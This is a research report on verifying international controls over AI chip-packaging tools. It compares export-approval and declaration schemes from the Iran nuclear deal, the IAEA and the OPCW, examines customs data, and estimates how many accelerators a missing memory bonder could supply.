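Unlike the Additional Protocol, the Iran channel required approval before export. It is a useful comparison for packaging tools because it covered dual-use goods.

Only governments could apply. *Exporting to Iran through the Procurement Channel*, the British government's guidance for companies, explains how a UK exporter began by applying for a national licence. If British officials had no objection, they sent the case to the UN Security Council, which passed it to the Procurement Working Group. The group's members were China, France, Germany, Iran, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the EU's foreign policy chief as coordinator. A request then went through these steps:

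1. The working group had 20 working days to make a recommendation, or 30 with an extension. Approval required consensus.
2. If the group recommended refusal, at least two members could send the case to the Joint Commission, the deal's main supervisory body, within five working days.
3. The Joint Commission had ten working days to decide, again by consensus.
4. The Security Council had five working days to approve or disapprove the request.

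The longest route took 50 working days. After approval, the UK issued the licence, and the exporter had to supply any missing contract and shipping details at least five days before the goods left. The exporting state also needed both the right and the ability to verify where and how the buyer used the goods.

If several states took part in a sale, the first to seek the transfer filed the request and could name the other states' companies in it, and approval then covered those companies too. A single request makes sense when a committee has to reach one decision. For declarations after the fact, a second state's report is more useful because it may reveal that the first state left something out.

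Washington Institute's *Iran's Procurement Channel (Part 1)* reports that many authorities expected the channel to receive a flood of requests, but only 37 had arrived by June 2018. The United States had left the deal the month before, and much of the trade passing through the channel was about to become punishable under US law. Only 15 more requests arrived over the next six and a half years. *Eighteenth six-month report of the Facilitator* (Frazier, 2024) lists 52 proposals from five states up to December 2024, of which 37 were approved, five were not and ten were withdrawn. The average case took 50 calendar days.

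These figures show that a group including both the United States and Iran could approve individual sales by consensus, but not that it could handle a busy trade. The channel received about six requests a year. A scheme for bonders would cover more than 200 machines, although one request could include a whole order. By May 2025 the working group had held 99 meetings, nearly two for every proposal it had received (Joint Commission, 2025).

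The channel ended amid a dispute over whether UN sanctions on Iran were back in force. In August 2025 France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the "snapback", a procedure for restoring sanctions that the UN had lifted under the deal. The UN secretariat considers that the sanctions returned on 27 September. The UN Secretary-General's *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025) records that China, Russia and Iran reject this and maintain that the whole arrangement expired on 18 October. Either way, the channel is closed. The Security Council's permanent members were still arguing about the sanctions the following June, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*.

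An approval system for packaging tools would face the same danger. If a major power left the treaty or disputed its rules, lawful sales could stop because members could not agree to approve them. Article VI of the draft AI treaty would have this problem because it requires consensus on each transfer. If the treaty required reports instead of approval, toolmakers could keep selling during a dispute, and the remaining members could keep filing declarations.

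The Iran deal also had lighter procedures for certain nuclear work. For agreed changes at two Iranian sites, states had to give ten days' notice rather than seek approval. For some light-water reactor equipment, they could notify the Security Council up to ten days after the transfer. The UN received ten notifications across two reporting periods, in the second halves of 2024 and 2025, but no new proposals for approval. This may reflect who was still trading with Iran more than the merits of notification, but it shows that notices can continue after requests for approval stop.

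For bonders, advance notice would be a reasonable compromise. The exporting state could file the declaration at least 30 days before shipment and confirm the date within ten days of shipment. The verification body could ask questions or prepare a visit, but it could not block the sale. If the buyer, end user or building changed before shipment, the state would file a new entry and the 30 days would start again. A toolmaker that sent its government the details when it accepted an order would often face no delay. But it would be disclosing a sale that a rival could still win, so the verification body would have to keep advance notices at least as secret as final declarations.

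## Checking exporters' reports against importers' records and trade data

An export declaration mostly repeats what the toolmaker told its government, so the verification body has to compare it with information from other sources. For nuclear exports, the IAEA uses import confirmations, states' declarations about their own nuclear industries, trade statistics, records of individual shipments, and reports of attempts to buy equipment.

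### How IAEA analysts compare their sources

The simplest check is to compare the item, quantity and date in the export report with those in the importing state's answer. Since the IAEA asks importing states only about exports it already knows of, this check can find errors in a report but not unreported exports.

Analysts also check whether the buyer had a declared use for the goods. *Panel Discussion* (Sevini, Rockwood and colleagues, 2023), a summary of a meeting of safeguards experts, notes that this comparison may show a state buying or making more than its declared nuclear industry needs. It adds that states sometimes leave parts of larger plants, or a component sent to a laboratory, out of their declarations because they don't think they have to report them. A gap in the figures can therefore come from a misreading of the rules.

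Customs records can help find exports that nobody declared. *Understanding nuclear trade* (Versino, Cojazzi and Contini) divides them into transaction records and trade statistics. A transaction record is close to the trader's customs declaration and can include a description of the goods, their value, the date, the port and the company names. Trade statistics add up these records by country, product type, and month or year. Transaction records are much more useful for tracing a machine, but each country decides whether to release them. The EU and some countries outside it also withhold statistics that would identify a single shipment.

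Goodman and Stern explain that if trade data point to a nuclear export missing from the exporting state's declaration, the IAEA has an inconsistency to resolve. Analysts examine each source separately and then together, giving more weight to reliable and detailed ones. They also use shipment dates to work out when an activity started or stopped. Some of these timelines have contradicted other information given to the IAEA.

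A failed attempt to buy equipment does not appear in customs data, since nothing crossed a border. Sevini and colleagues describe a voluntary programme through which governments and companies tell the IAEA about such attempts. This could work well for bonders because only about a dozen companies make them. A buyer with something to hide would probably have to approach several, and one might report a trading company that wanted four machines but would not name the plant they were for.

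### The rotor-tube case

*States' reporting of Annex II exports (AP)*, a paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains how export reports help show whether a state's declared nuclear activities are consistent. In a fictitious case, State A makes about 10,000 centrifuge rotor tubes, assembles about 3,000 centrifuges and exports 1,000 tubes to State B. The table lists the questions each figure raises.

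| Figure | Where it comes from | Questions for analysts |
|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 tubes made | State A's declaration of its manufacturing | Do its machines and raw materials fit that output? How many tubes failed testing? |
| About 3,000 centrifuges assembled | State A's declaration of its manufacturing | How many tubes does each one use? Which declared plant needs them? |
| 1,000 tubes exported | State A's export report | Did State B receive them all? Does it declare any work on centrifuges? |
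| Up to 6,000 tubes left over | Subtraction | Are they in storage or scrapped, or did State A assemble or export more than it declared? |

The remainder is 6,000 only if each centrifuge contains one tube, but some designs join several end to end to make a longer rotor. If each centrifuge contained three, 3,000 centrifuges would use 9,000 tubes, and the exports would account for the rest. Analysts need to know the design to tell whether any tubes are missing.

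State B may also confirm that all 1,000 exported tubes arrived but declare no work on centrifuges. The records then match, but the purchase makes no sense. Matching establishes only that the tubes moved from one state to the other. Analysts need to know about State B's nuclear industry to judge why it wanted them.

### The same case with bonders

Suppose toolmakers in State A build 200 thermocompression bonders in a year. Plants in State A install 70 of them, and State A reports exporting 100 to State B. The remaining 30 may be unsold, on loan to customers, or in a hidden plant. The export declarations cover only the 100, so the verification body would also need figures for production and domestic sales to calculate the remainder.

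State B confirms that 96 of the 100 bonders have arrived. Because each has a serial number and its own row in the declaration, the verification body knows which four are missing and where they were supposed to go.

Of the 96 bonders that arrived, 80 are in plants that State B has declared as makers of AI memory, and 16 went to other companies. Those 16 may be packaging networking chips or graphics processors, so their presence is not suspicious in itself, as a rotor tube would be in a state with no centrifuges. Inspectors cannot tell from the records how the 16 bonders are used, but they can check the 16 addresses listed there.

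Sales of other tools on the list provide a further check. If a new plant has bought bonders but State B's yearly totals show no sale of grinders or temporary bonding equipment to it, the plant may be getting thinned dies from somewhere else. Alternatively, it may have bought used grinders, or new ones from a supplier outside the scheme.

Bonders also last for years, so the count has to carry over from one year to the next. If State B had 150 at the start of the year, received 96, sold ten abroad and scrapped six, its owners should be able to show 230 at the end. An error in the first inventory after the treaty comes into force would carry over too, so that inventory is especially important.

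### Innocent causes of a mismatch

The best evidence on why two governments' records differ comes from the chemical trade. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Many of the chemicals it monitors have ordinary industrial uses, as bonders do. States declare how much of each chemical they traded with every other country that year, and the OPCW's secretariat compares the exporter's and importer's figures.

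OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) lists the usual causes of differences between exporters' and importers' reports. Many are clerical. An official may write "1,500 tonnes", which means one and a half tonnes in some countries and fifteen hundred in others, or enter litres where the form asks for kilograms. A shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January produces a mismatch in each year. A government may also not know about goods that passed through a free port on its territory.

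The table applies the causes most relevant to machines, and adds returned machines.

| Cause | How it could happen with a bonder | What would explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The machine leaves in December and arrives in January | Dates of dispatch and arrival |
| Transit | The exporter names the country where the machine changed ships | Final destination and end user |
| Classification | The exporter lists a thermocompression bonder; the importer sees a general chip placer and reports nothing | Model and configuration |
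| Unit counts | The exporter reports one machine; the importer reports three crates, or two bonding heads | Serial numbers |
| Returned machines | A demonstration machine goes home before the importer compiles its records | A return declaration that cites the original row |

Agreed definitions prevent some of these errors. The World Trade Organization (WTO) quotes the definitions used by the chemical convention's members, under which goods merely in transit count as neither imports nor exports. OPCW (2024) adds, in its French-language guidance on declarations, that the exporter is the country that dispatched the chemical, even if another country produced it. It warns that customs officers, billing agents and trading companies may use these words differently. If a Dutch company builds a bonder in Malaysia and sells it through an office in Singapore, three sets of paperwork could easily list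 three different countries of export.

Thresholds can cause mismatches even when both governments set the same one. In one of the OPCW's examples, two states each require traders to report a chemical only above one tonne. Several small exporters in the first state fall below the limit, so it declares exports of 1.2 tonnes, while the second state declares imports of 2.6 tonnes. The illustrative list of packaging tools avoids this problem because it has no minimum quantity, but it has limits on placement error and die thickness. Two engineers could disagree about whether the list covers a machine near one of those limits. The verification body could reduce such cases by publishing a list of models it considers covered.

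### How often declarations match in practice

In the latest figures, from OPCW (2025), states' declarations for 2023 contained 1,613 transfers of the chemicals in Schedules 2 and 3, the two lists with the most industrial trade. Of these, 807 were above the quantity at which states must declare them, and 567 of those (70 per cent), involving 89 states, showed a discrepancy.

The discrepancy rate has hardly changed. Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) reports that 581 of 817 transfers, or 71 per cent, had discrepancies in 2019, when the convention had been in force for more than 20 years. A transfer counts as a discrepancy when one side declares nothing or when the two quantities differ by more than the declaration threshold, so small differences do not explain the result. Late declarations may explain some of it. Of the 102 states that filed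 annual declarations in 2024, 26 missed the deadline.

For Schedule 1, which covers the most dangerous chemicals, including nerve agents, the records match almost perfectly. Of the 29 transfers declared for 2023, both governments reported 28, and only the receiving state reported the other. The convention requires both governments to notify the OPCW of each Schedule 1 transfer at least 30 days ahead, whereas for the other schedules they report annual totals by country and chemical. Schedule 1 also has far fewer transfers to track. So few cases give a rough estimate of the failure rate at best.

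Declarations of bonders would look more like those for Schedule 1 chemicals. Each machine would have its own row and serial number, and the exporting state would give 30 days' notice. The main difference is that under the Additional Protocol's rule, the importing state would report only on request. The chemical figures are a good argument for making importers report bonders without being asked.

The mismatch rate matters because officials have to tell a real diversion from errors. Suppose a buyer diverts one of 200 exported bonders and this produces a mismatch. Officials would find it among about seven innocent cases at the Schedule 1 rate, few enough to investigate them all, but among about 140 at the rate for the other chemicals. An office planned for a 1 per cent mismatch rate, which would give two or three cases a year for the narrowest list, would be too small at either rate.

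Part of the OPCW's procedure for resolving discrepancies is worth copying. The secretariat writes to the states concerned, and each chooses a cause from a list on the reply form. Each state refers to the case by a code so that an ordinary email does not reveal its trading partner. OPCW (2025) also describes a workshop at which officials from 16 states compared ways of finding and resolving discrepancies.

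One option on the form, "not identified", lets a state confirm its own figure without explaining the difference. That may be acceptable for a few tonnes of an industrial chemical, where both governments may have rounded or estimated. It would not be acceptable for a bonder, because each machine has a serial number and a physical location.

### When the receiving state reports nothing

An exporter's report is useful even without an importer's record to match it against. Export reports cover buyers without an Additional Protocol, and they tell the IAEA about states with very little nuclear material, where it has few other sources. Goodman and Stern add that the reports help the IAEA check the first declaration of a state that has just joined. If China stayed outside a packaging-tool scheme for five years and then joined, South Korean, Japanese and Dutch reports from those years would show which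 machines its first inventory should include.

The OPCW also receives reports of exports to countries outside its convention, which have no duty to declare anything. For 2023, seven member states declared exports of four Schedule 3 chemicals to three such countries.

Reports from several suppliers can also support one another. If South Korea reports bonders and Japan reports grinders going to the same address in a non-member state, the verification body has good reason to think there is a stacking plant there, even if the host government has said nothing. It could then look for the plant in satellite images or ask member states what they know about the company at that address.

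An exporter's report goes out of date quickly, though. The verification body would not learn from it whether the machine arrived, whether the buyer resold it, or how many bonders the plant bought from local makers. A member state that fails to confirm a reported bonder has broken a rule, which gives the verification body grounds to press it. A non-member's failure to reply is harder to interpret, because the state may have something to hide or may just ignore letters from an organisation it never joined.

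### Where bonders and grinders appear in customs data

If a supplier state leaves a sale out of its declarations, customs data may be the only other record of it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists customs data among ten ways to check compliance with an AI treaty, and suggests looking for a surge in imports of AI chips or other critical components that far exceeds what a region's declared facilities need. A government can make this check without the suspected state's permission.

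To look for bonders in this way, an analyst needs the right customs code. Customs authorities classify goods by the Harmonized System, which has about 5,000 product groups, each with a six-digit code that most countries share. Chipmaking machines fall under heading 8486, and bonders belong in 8486.40, which covers machines for assembling chips. According to the UN Statistics Division's *Classification Detail*, the same code also covers machines for making and repairing masks (the patterned plates used in lithography) and machines for lifting and loading wafers.

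Countries can add their own digits to the code, but the longer codes can still group different kinds of machines together. In the eight-digit code shown in the Philippine National Trade Repository's *Commodity Details*, machines that attach dies fall under the same code as wire bonders, encapsulation equipment and automated wafer transport. South Korea's ten-digit code is narrower, but Treayo's *Machines for bonding semiconductor die, washing wafers, carrier or tube*, a page on a private tariff site, shows that it still groups die bonders with machines for washing wafers. Neither code distinguishes bonders that can stack memory from those that glue down cheap sensors.

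Thinning tools are harder to assign to a tariff code. USITC's *Section XVI*, the part of the US tariff that covers machinery, lists wafer grinders with the equipment that prepares blank wafers, which suggests code 8486.10. But a memory maker grinds its wafers after the circuits are on them, so the same machine could fall under 8486.20, the code for chip-making equipment.

In *The tariff classification of an automatic dicing saw from Japan* (2026), U.S. Customs and Border Protection classified a saw that cuts finished wafers into dies under 8486.20. A customs broker had proposed classifying it as an assembly machine, under 8486.40, but the agency ruled that cutting comes before assembly proper. By the same reasoning, a grinder that thins finished wafers would also belong under 8486.20. If Japan recorded the grinder under 8486.10 and the United States under 8486.20, their statistics would differ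 even though both had reported honestly.

Trade under these codes runs to billions of dollars a year. *848640 (Harmonized System 2007 for 6-digit)*, from the trade data site OEC, puts world trade in 8486.40 at $10.5 billion in 2023. For 8486.10, OEC gives $4.2 billion, with Japan the largest exporter at $1.86 billion. South Korea alone imported about $12.5 billion of machines under 8486.20 in a year, according to the WTO. One grinder, at the $2 million assumed earlier for a Japanese tool, would be about one part in 6,000 of South Korea's total.

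### What the Joint Research Centre learned from nuclear codes

The Joint Research Centre has spent years testing how much customs codes reveal about nuclear trade. Versino, Heine and colleagues (2023), in *Nuclear Trade Atlas*, estimate the chance that goods under a given code are for nuclear use by multiplying two probabilities:

P(nuclear use | code) = P(listed item | code) × P(nuclear use | listed item)

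The first factor on the right is the share of trade under the code that meets a Nuclear Suppliers Group specification. The second is the share of those listed goods that go to nuclear uses. Experts estimated only the order of magnitude of each. The researchers dropped the codes that scored poorly, which left 17 commodities.

Uranium ore, fuel elements and reactors received the highest rating. Nickel powder and tungsten articles were rated low because most of them go to other industries. The code for machines that separate isotopes got only a medium rating, although it sounds as if it covers only nuclear equipment.

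By a similar estimate, annual revenue from thermocompression bonders sold for HBM equals about 4 per cent of the 10.5 billion dollars traded under 8486.40. That revenue was about 348 million dollars in the first nine months of 2025, or roughly 460 million a year. Even if all these bonders were used for AI memory, more than 95 per cent of the trade under the code would be in other goods. The comparison mixes two years. The revenue figure also includes Hanmi's sales to SK hynix inside South Korea, which do not appear in trade statistics, so the true share is probably lower.

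Price can narrow the search. In their earlier paper on nuclear trade, Versino and colleagues looked for pressure transducers, which are used in enrichment plants and share a customs code with ordinary pressure gauges. The controlled models cost around 1,000 dollars each, so the researchers took two years of monthly exports to one unnamed country and kept only the records with an average price between 800 and 1,200 dollars. Analysts could not prove from the remaining records that anyone had bought controlled transducers, but they had specific shipments to ask about.

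Bonders for HBM are also expensive for their class, so the method could work when few machines are traded. It fails when a month's total mixes different goods. Suppose a country imports two HBM bonders at two million dollars each and 20 wire bonders at an assumed 100,000 dollars each in the same month. The record would show 22 machines worth six million dollars, an average of about 270,000 dollars each, so a search for two-million-dollar machines would miss the HBM bonders.

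### One trade route from both sides

Exporters and importers each report their trade, so an analyst can compare the two sets of figures, known as mirror statistics. The table compares them for goods going from South Korea to Singapore in 2024, using UN data published in Trading Economics' *South Korea Exports of machinery, nuclear reactors, boilers to Singapore* and *Singapore Imports from South Korea of Machinery, nuclear reactors, boilers*. The machinery category is chapter 84 of the Harmonized System, which includes all chipmaking machines under heading 8486.

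| Goods | South Korea's figure | Singapore's figure | Singapore's figure is |
|---|---|---|---|
| All goods | $18.22 billion | $28.73 billion | 58% higher |
| All machinery in chapter 84 | $1.84 billion | $2.22 billion | 21% higher |
| Parts for computers and office machines | $307 million | $590 million | 92% higher |
| Equipment for heating and cooling materials | $66 million | $83 million | 25% higher |
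| Parts for piston engines | $233 million | $81 million | 65% lower |

Import values usually include freight and insurance, but that normally adds only a few per cent. Countries also tend to record imports by where the goods were made and exports by their last known destination. Korean goods that reach Singapore through a warehouse in a third country can therefore appear in Singapore's figures but not in South Korea's. For the engine parts, South Korea's figure is the higher one, perhaps because many of them only passed through Singapore. The differences partly cancel out, so the total for machinery looks more accurate than some of the lines within it.

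The gap for machinery is 380 million dollars, enough to buy 190 bonders at two million dollars each. That is close to a year's world sales of thermocompression bonders for HBM, and the gap is for just one route between two countries with well-run customs services. Nobody could find ten undeclared bonders by comparing such totals. The figures for heading 8486 alone might match more or less closely.

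Some datasets, including one that the *Nuclear Trade Atlas* relies on, combine exporters' and importers' figures into a single estimate. This is sensible for studying trade patterns, but it removes the disagreements between buyer and seller that an analyst would want to see for verification. The verification body should therefore keep both original figures.

### Making customs data useful

The surge that Wasil and colleagues describe would be easiest to see in a country with almost no chip industry. Ten bonders worth 20 million dollars would not stand out in South Korea's imports, but they might multiply the usual figure for a country that buys little under 8486.40. The operator of a hidden plant could avoid attention by building it in a country that already imports many such machines. Wasil and colleagues say a state could evade customs checks on chips by making them locally, and it could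 likewise evade checks on bonders by buying them from a domestic maker.

The cited precedent is Blue Lantern, a US programme for monitoring arms exports. Its officials check individual deals before and after shipment rather than searching statistics for unusual totals, so it supports using detailed records about known buyers more than it supports searching for surges.

The verification body would do better to search by company. Only about a dozen firms make most of the listed tools, so member states' customs services could give the body every export record that names one of those firms, whatever code the shipper used. In related work, a paper by the US International Trade Commission (USITC) traces the foreign sources of chipmaking equipment for four semiconductor companies, by country and supplier.

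A treaty would have to require members to hand over these customs records, because many governments do not publish them. Officials could then compare each record with the declarations by date, value and destination, and ask about any shipment of a complete machine that has no matching declaration. Used machines sold by independent dealers would still be hard to find, since the customs form might not name the maker. A toolmaker trying to hide a sale could also describe a bonder as spare parts on both its declaration and its export customs form. The buyer's import record is a better check against this, unless the buyer helped write the false description.

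## Estimating how many AI chips an undeclared tool could support

If a bonder is missing from the records, the verification body needs to know how much it could contribute to a violation. Four missing bonders would matter far more if each could stack memory for ten thousand accelerators a year than if each could do so for only ten. The IAEA uses standard quantities to judge missing nuclear material. Governments have not agreed on an equivalent for packaging tools, but public figures on bonders allow a rough estimate.

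### The nuclear yardstick

In the 2022 edition of its safeguards glossary, the IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a bomb "cannot be excluded". This is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The figures allow for losses in manufacturing. The IAEA also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb parts, from 7–10 days for plutonium metal to 3–12 months for low-enriched uranium.

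These thresholds affect how often inspectors visit a plant. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often. The agency is short of money, so any change is politically sensitive. Governments paying for an AI treaty's inspections would have a similar reason to prefer a high threshold.

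The IAEA's table sets fixed amounts only for materials, such as eight kilograms of plutonium, and not for equipment such as rotor tubes. A bonder keeps stacking memory for as long as it runs, so a quantity of concern for bonders has to account for both their speed and how long they might stay hidden.

### A model for stacking memory

Suppose a bonder stacks HBM one die at a time and completes each joint as it goes. The number of accelerators it could supply with memory is:

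accelerators per year = T × r × h × yⁿ / (n × s)

- T is the number of bonders.
- r is the number of dies each bonder places per hour.
- h is the number of productive hours per year.
- y is the yield of each placement, meaning the share that succeed.
- n is the number of memory dies per stack.
- s is the number of stacks per accelerator.

The bonders make T × r × h placements a year. Each stack takes n placements, so they can start (T × r × h) / n stacks. A stack works only if all n placements succeed, which happens with probability yⁿ. Dividing the number of working stacks by s gives the number of accelerators.

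The model assumes that the bonder does no other work and never runs out of good dies. It also assumes that every placement has the same chance of success, that a failed placement ruins the whole stack, and that the plant discovers this only when the stack is finished. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025) use the same kind of formula in *Scaling the Memory Wall* but call it overly simple, because small flaws that are harmless in the lower layers can add up and spoil a tall stack.

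For the example, n is 12, as in the Samsung memory described in TechInsights' *Samsung 12Hi HBM from AMD MI350X Floorplan Analysis* (2025). The number of stacks, s, is 8, the figure AI Frontiers gives for Huawei's Ascend 910C. Each accelerator then needs 96 placements, before allowing for losses.

The bonder's speed is harder to estimate. Besi's product page for a thermocompression bonder, *Datacon 8800 TC advanced*, lists up to 1,000 units an hour and uptime above 95 per cent. Makers quote such figures for good conditions. SemiAnalysis' *Advanced Packaging Part 3*, from 2022, gives 500 to 1,000 dies an hour for an advanced machine. First-generation bonders placed only a few hundred an hour, according to *High Productivity Thermo Compression Flip Chip Bonding*.

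Manufacturers do not publish the yield of individual placements, but reported yields for finished memory allow a rough estimate. *Samsung HBM4 yield nears 80% as production race with SK Hynix* (Wang, 2026) puts Samsung's yield close to 80 per cent. *消息称 SK 海力士 HBM4 良率已突破 70%* (杨, 2026) relays a report of more than 70 per cent at SK hynix, which has not published a figure. If stacking caused all the losses in a twelve-die stack, about 98.2 per cent of placements would succeed at Samsung and 97.1 per cent at SK hynix. Chip making and other steps also cause losses, so the true placement yields are probably higher.

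### Low, middle and high cases

The low case represents an old machine in an inexperienced plant. The high case uses Besi's figures and assumes the plant runs day and night. The working hours in the other two cases are assumptions.

| For one bonder | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placements per hour (r) | 300 | 750 | 1,000 |
| Productive hours per year (h) | 4,000 | 6,000 | 8,322 |
| Yield of each placement (y) | 95% | 98% | 99% |
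| Stacks that work (y¹²) | 54% | 78% | 89% |
| Accelerators supplied per year | 6,800 | 36,800 | 76,800 |

In the middle case, the bonder makes 750 × 6,000 = 4.5 million placements a year. At 96 placements per accelerator, that is enough for 46,875 accelerators, and 78 per cent of that is about 36,800. This excludes losses when another machine mounts the memory beside the processor. If only 70 per cent of packaged chips work, as AI Frontiers assumes for Chinese production, the total falls to about 25,700.

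Over these ranges, speed affects the result most. Changing only the speed, r, in the middle case gives between 14,700 and 49,000 accelerators. Changing only the hours gives 24,500 to 51,000, and changing only the yield gives 25,300 to 41,500. But a small change in yield has a large effect, because the yield is raised to the twelfth power. A drop from 99 to 98 per cent reduces output by more than a tenth, and at 90 per cent only 28 per cent of stacks would work.

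The accelerator's design affects the estimate nearly as much as the bonder's speed. Nvidia's H100 uses five stacks of eight memory dies, or 40 placements. The middle-case bonder could stack enough memory for about 95,700 H100s a year, so a hidden plant could get more chips from the same machine by choosing an older design.

Micron's production offers a rough check on the model, because the company joins each die as it stacks it. Micron made 40,000 to 50,000 HBM wafers a month in 2025, according to 권 (2026), in *美 마이크론, HBM 생산능력 2배 확대…삼성·SK 격차 줄인다*. Assuming each wafer provides 500 usable dies, Micron would have needed 53 to 67 bonders under the middle-case figures. In April 2025, TrendForce relayed a report that Micron had recently ordered about 50 bonders from Hanmi, after receiving dozens the year before. Some of those machines may have been for later expansion, and Micron may have had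 others, so the check confirms only the order of magnitude. Under the low-case figures, Micron would have needed at least 200 bonders, which suggests that an experienced manufacturer gets much more output from each bonder than the low case assumes.

### Other stacking methods and thinning tools

SK hynix places the dies first, then joins them all at once. This process has a higher throughput than joining die by die, according to Eitan's *Thermocompression Bonding with Active Oxide Removal*, a paper from the toolmaker ASMPT. SK hynix plans to keep using it through Nvidia's Rubin generation of accelerators, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

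For this process, r counts only placements, and the joining step needs its own yield in the model. Placement can be much faster. A brochure for Besi's *Datacon 8800 TC advanced* rates it at 1,000 units an hour when it dips each die in flux, a liquid that cleans the metal before soldering, and 4,000 without dipping. If a memory plant could reach the higher rate with the middle-case hours and yields, one bonder could supply about 196,000 accelerators a year. The oven or the moulding equipment might then limit output.

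The original formula fits hybrid bonders that place single dies better, but the inputs differ. Besi lists a speed of up to 2,000 chips an hour for its *Datacon 8800 CHAMEO ultra plus AC*, but that is for a "dry cycle", which tests the machine's movements and is not a production rate. Patel and colleagues say acceptable yields are very difficult to achieve even for two layers. A hybrid bonder twice as fast as the middle-case machine would supply no more accelerators if its placement yield were about 92.5 per cent instead of 98.

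Wafer-to-wafer bonding needs a different model, because each operation joins every die on two wafers. In an example from an interviewee for the research service In Practise, one minute of alignment joins 100 dies, while placing them singly at one minute each would take 100 minutes. But the plant cannot remove bad dies before bonding. If twelve wafers were stacked and 90 per cent of the dies on each were good, only 28 per cent of the stacks would contain no bad die, even with perfect bonding.

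The output of thinning tools is also counted in wafers, so r in the formula becomes the number of wafers per hour multiplied by the usable dies on each. At an assumed ten wafers an hour and 500 dies per wafer, one grinder working 6,000 hours a year could thin enough dies for about 245,000 accelerators, which would take nearly seven middle-case bonders to match. But a missing grinder is weaker evidence of a violation than a missing bonder, because most grinders thin ordinary chips.

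### How many missing bonders should prompt a question

The table shows how long one bonder would take to stack the memory for 16 accelerators and for three larger groups. Sixteen is the limit outside monitored facilities in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The table counts each accelerator as one H100, which probably understates its computing power. The times exclude installing the bonder and building the rest of the accelerator.

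| Accelerators | Why this number | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | The draft treaty's limit outside monitored facilities | 21 hours | 4 hours | 2 hours |
| 1,600 | Could reach the draft's upper training limit in about a week | 86 days | 16 days | 8 days |
| 10,000 | Roughly the smallest data centre satellites reliably detect | 18 months | 14 weeks | 7 weeks |
| 100,000 | A much looser treaty, for illustration | 15 years | 2.7 years | 1.3 years |

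Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts. A hidden cluster of 1,600 chips would be far above the draft treaty's limit but might be too small for satellites to find. Tool records would be most useful for clusters between these two limits.

The number of missing bonders that should worry the verification body is Q / (a × t), where Q is the number of accelerators of concern, a is the yearly output of one bonder, and t is the number of years a bonder might stay hidden. With Q at 1,600 and t at one year, the threshold is 0.24 bonders in the low case, 0.04 in the middle case and 0.02 in the high case. All three are below one, so a single missing bonder should prompt a question.

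This conclusion is more reliable than the estimates behind it, because the low and high cases both give a threshold of one bonder even though they differ by a factor of eleven. If the quantity of concern were 10,000 accelerators, the low case would allow one missing bonder, and the middle and high cases would allow none. A treaty that followed the IAEA's standard of what "cannot be excluded" would use the high case. Only a treaty concerned with roughly 100,000 accelerators could allow one bonder to be missing for a year, and it could not allow two.

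With a threshold of one, officials could not accept the small discrepancies that the IAEA can accept when it measures bulk material. They would have to investigate every unexplained bonder, though many cases would turn out to be clerical errors. They would also have to do so quickly, because in the middle case a bonder could stack the memory for 1,600 accelerators in 16 days. Under the nuclear reporting schedule, an export can go unreported for five months.

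### Why a tool count gives only an upper bound

A plant's output depends on which of these runs out first: bonding capacity, memory wafers, processors, or the capacity to mount memory and processors together. At full speed, the middle-case bonder would use 4.5 million memory dies a year, or about 750 wafers a month, and could supply 36,800 accelerators a year. If its owner could obtain only 100 wafers a month, it could supply about 4,900.

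Ordinary DRAM wafers could not be stacked into HBM, because they lack the copper columns that connect the layers. Patel and colleagues identify the tools for making these columns as the main bottleneck in converting ordinary memory production to HBM. The owner of a hidden bonder would also need those tools, or a supply of wafers in which someone else had already made the columns.

Counting tools can lead to a large overestimate of Chinese accelerator production. AI Frontiers expects Chinese manufacturers to make about 7 million units of HBM in 2026, enough for around 600,000 accelerators. It calls the units dies, but its arithmetic works only if they are finished stacks. Even if every stack had twelve dies, about 24 middle-case bonders could assemble them all. An analyst who found 50 bonders in China and applied the model with the same 70 per cent packaging yield would estimate about 1.3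 million accelerators, more than twice AI Frontiers' figure.

World figures also suggest that bonders are rarely the scarcest input. In July 2024 Hanmi could build 264 bonders a year, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'HBM Boom' Equipment Sales Surge*. In the middle case, the bonders built in one year could supply 9.7 million accelerators annually, nearly half of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count worldwide.

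The other limits would do less to prevent a small hidden cluster. Memory for 1,600 accelerators would take about 390 wafers, less than 1 per cent of Micron's average monthly output in 2025. The owner would also need at least 1,600 processors. A missing bonder is therefore much more worrying if wafers or processors are missing too.

The upper bound applies only to the missing bonders, but a declared plant could also make undeclared stacks on its own machines. Stacking the memory for 1,600 accelerators would take a plant with 60 middle-case bonders less than 0.1 per cent of a year's work. To detect that, inspectors would have to count the memory dies entering the plant and the stacks leaving it.

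## Tools that export declarations would not show

A single hidden bonder could supply a forbidden cluster, so the verification body would also need to know about machines that never appear in an export declaration. These would include tools that states make for their own plants, tools installed before reporting began, and tools that buyers obtain covertly.

South Korea probably has the largest domestic trade in these machines today, since Hanmi sells bonders to SK hynix and SEMES makes them for its parent, Samsung. China could become the harder case, because its government wants Chinese plants to use Chinese tools and other members of a treaty would see little of that trade.

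### How far Chinese toolmakers have come

Chinese companies now sell thinning tools in commercial numbers and hybrid bonders in small numbers. For thermocompression bonders, public evidence still mostly covers samples and prototypes. Most of the figures come from the companies themselves.

Hwatsing, best known for its wafer polishers, has made the most progress. In June 2026 the Shanghai Stock Exchange questioned its plan to raise up to 4 billion yuan from investors, a ceiling the company then lowered to about 3.8 billion. Hwatsing replied that it had shipped more than 20 thinning tools and, at the end of May, had 39 on order. It won its first bulk orders in 2025, and its customers include leading Chinese memory makers and packaging companies.

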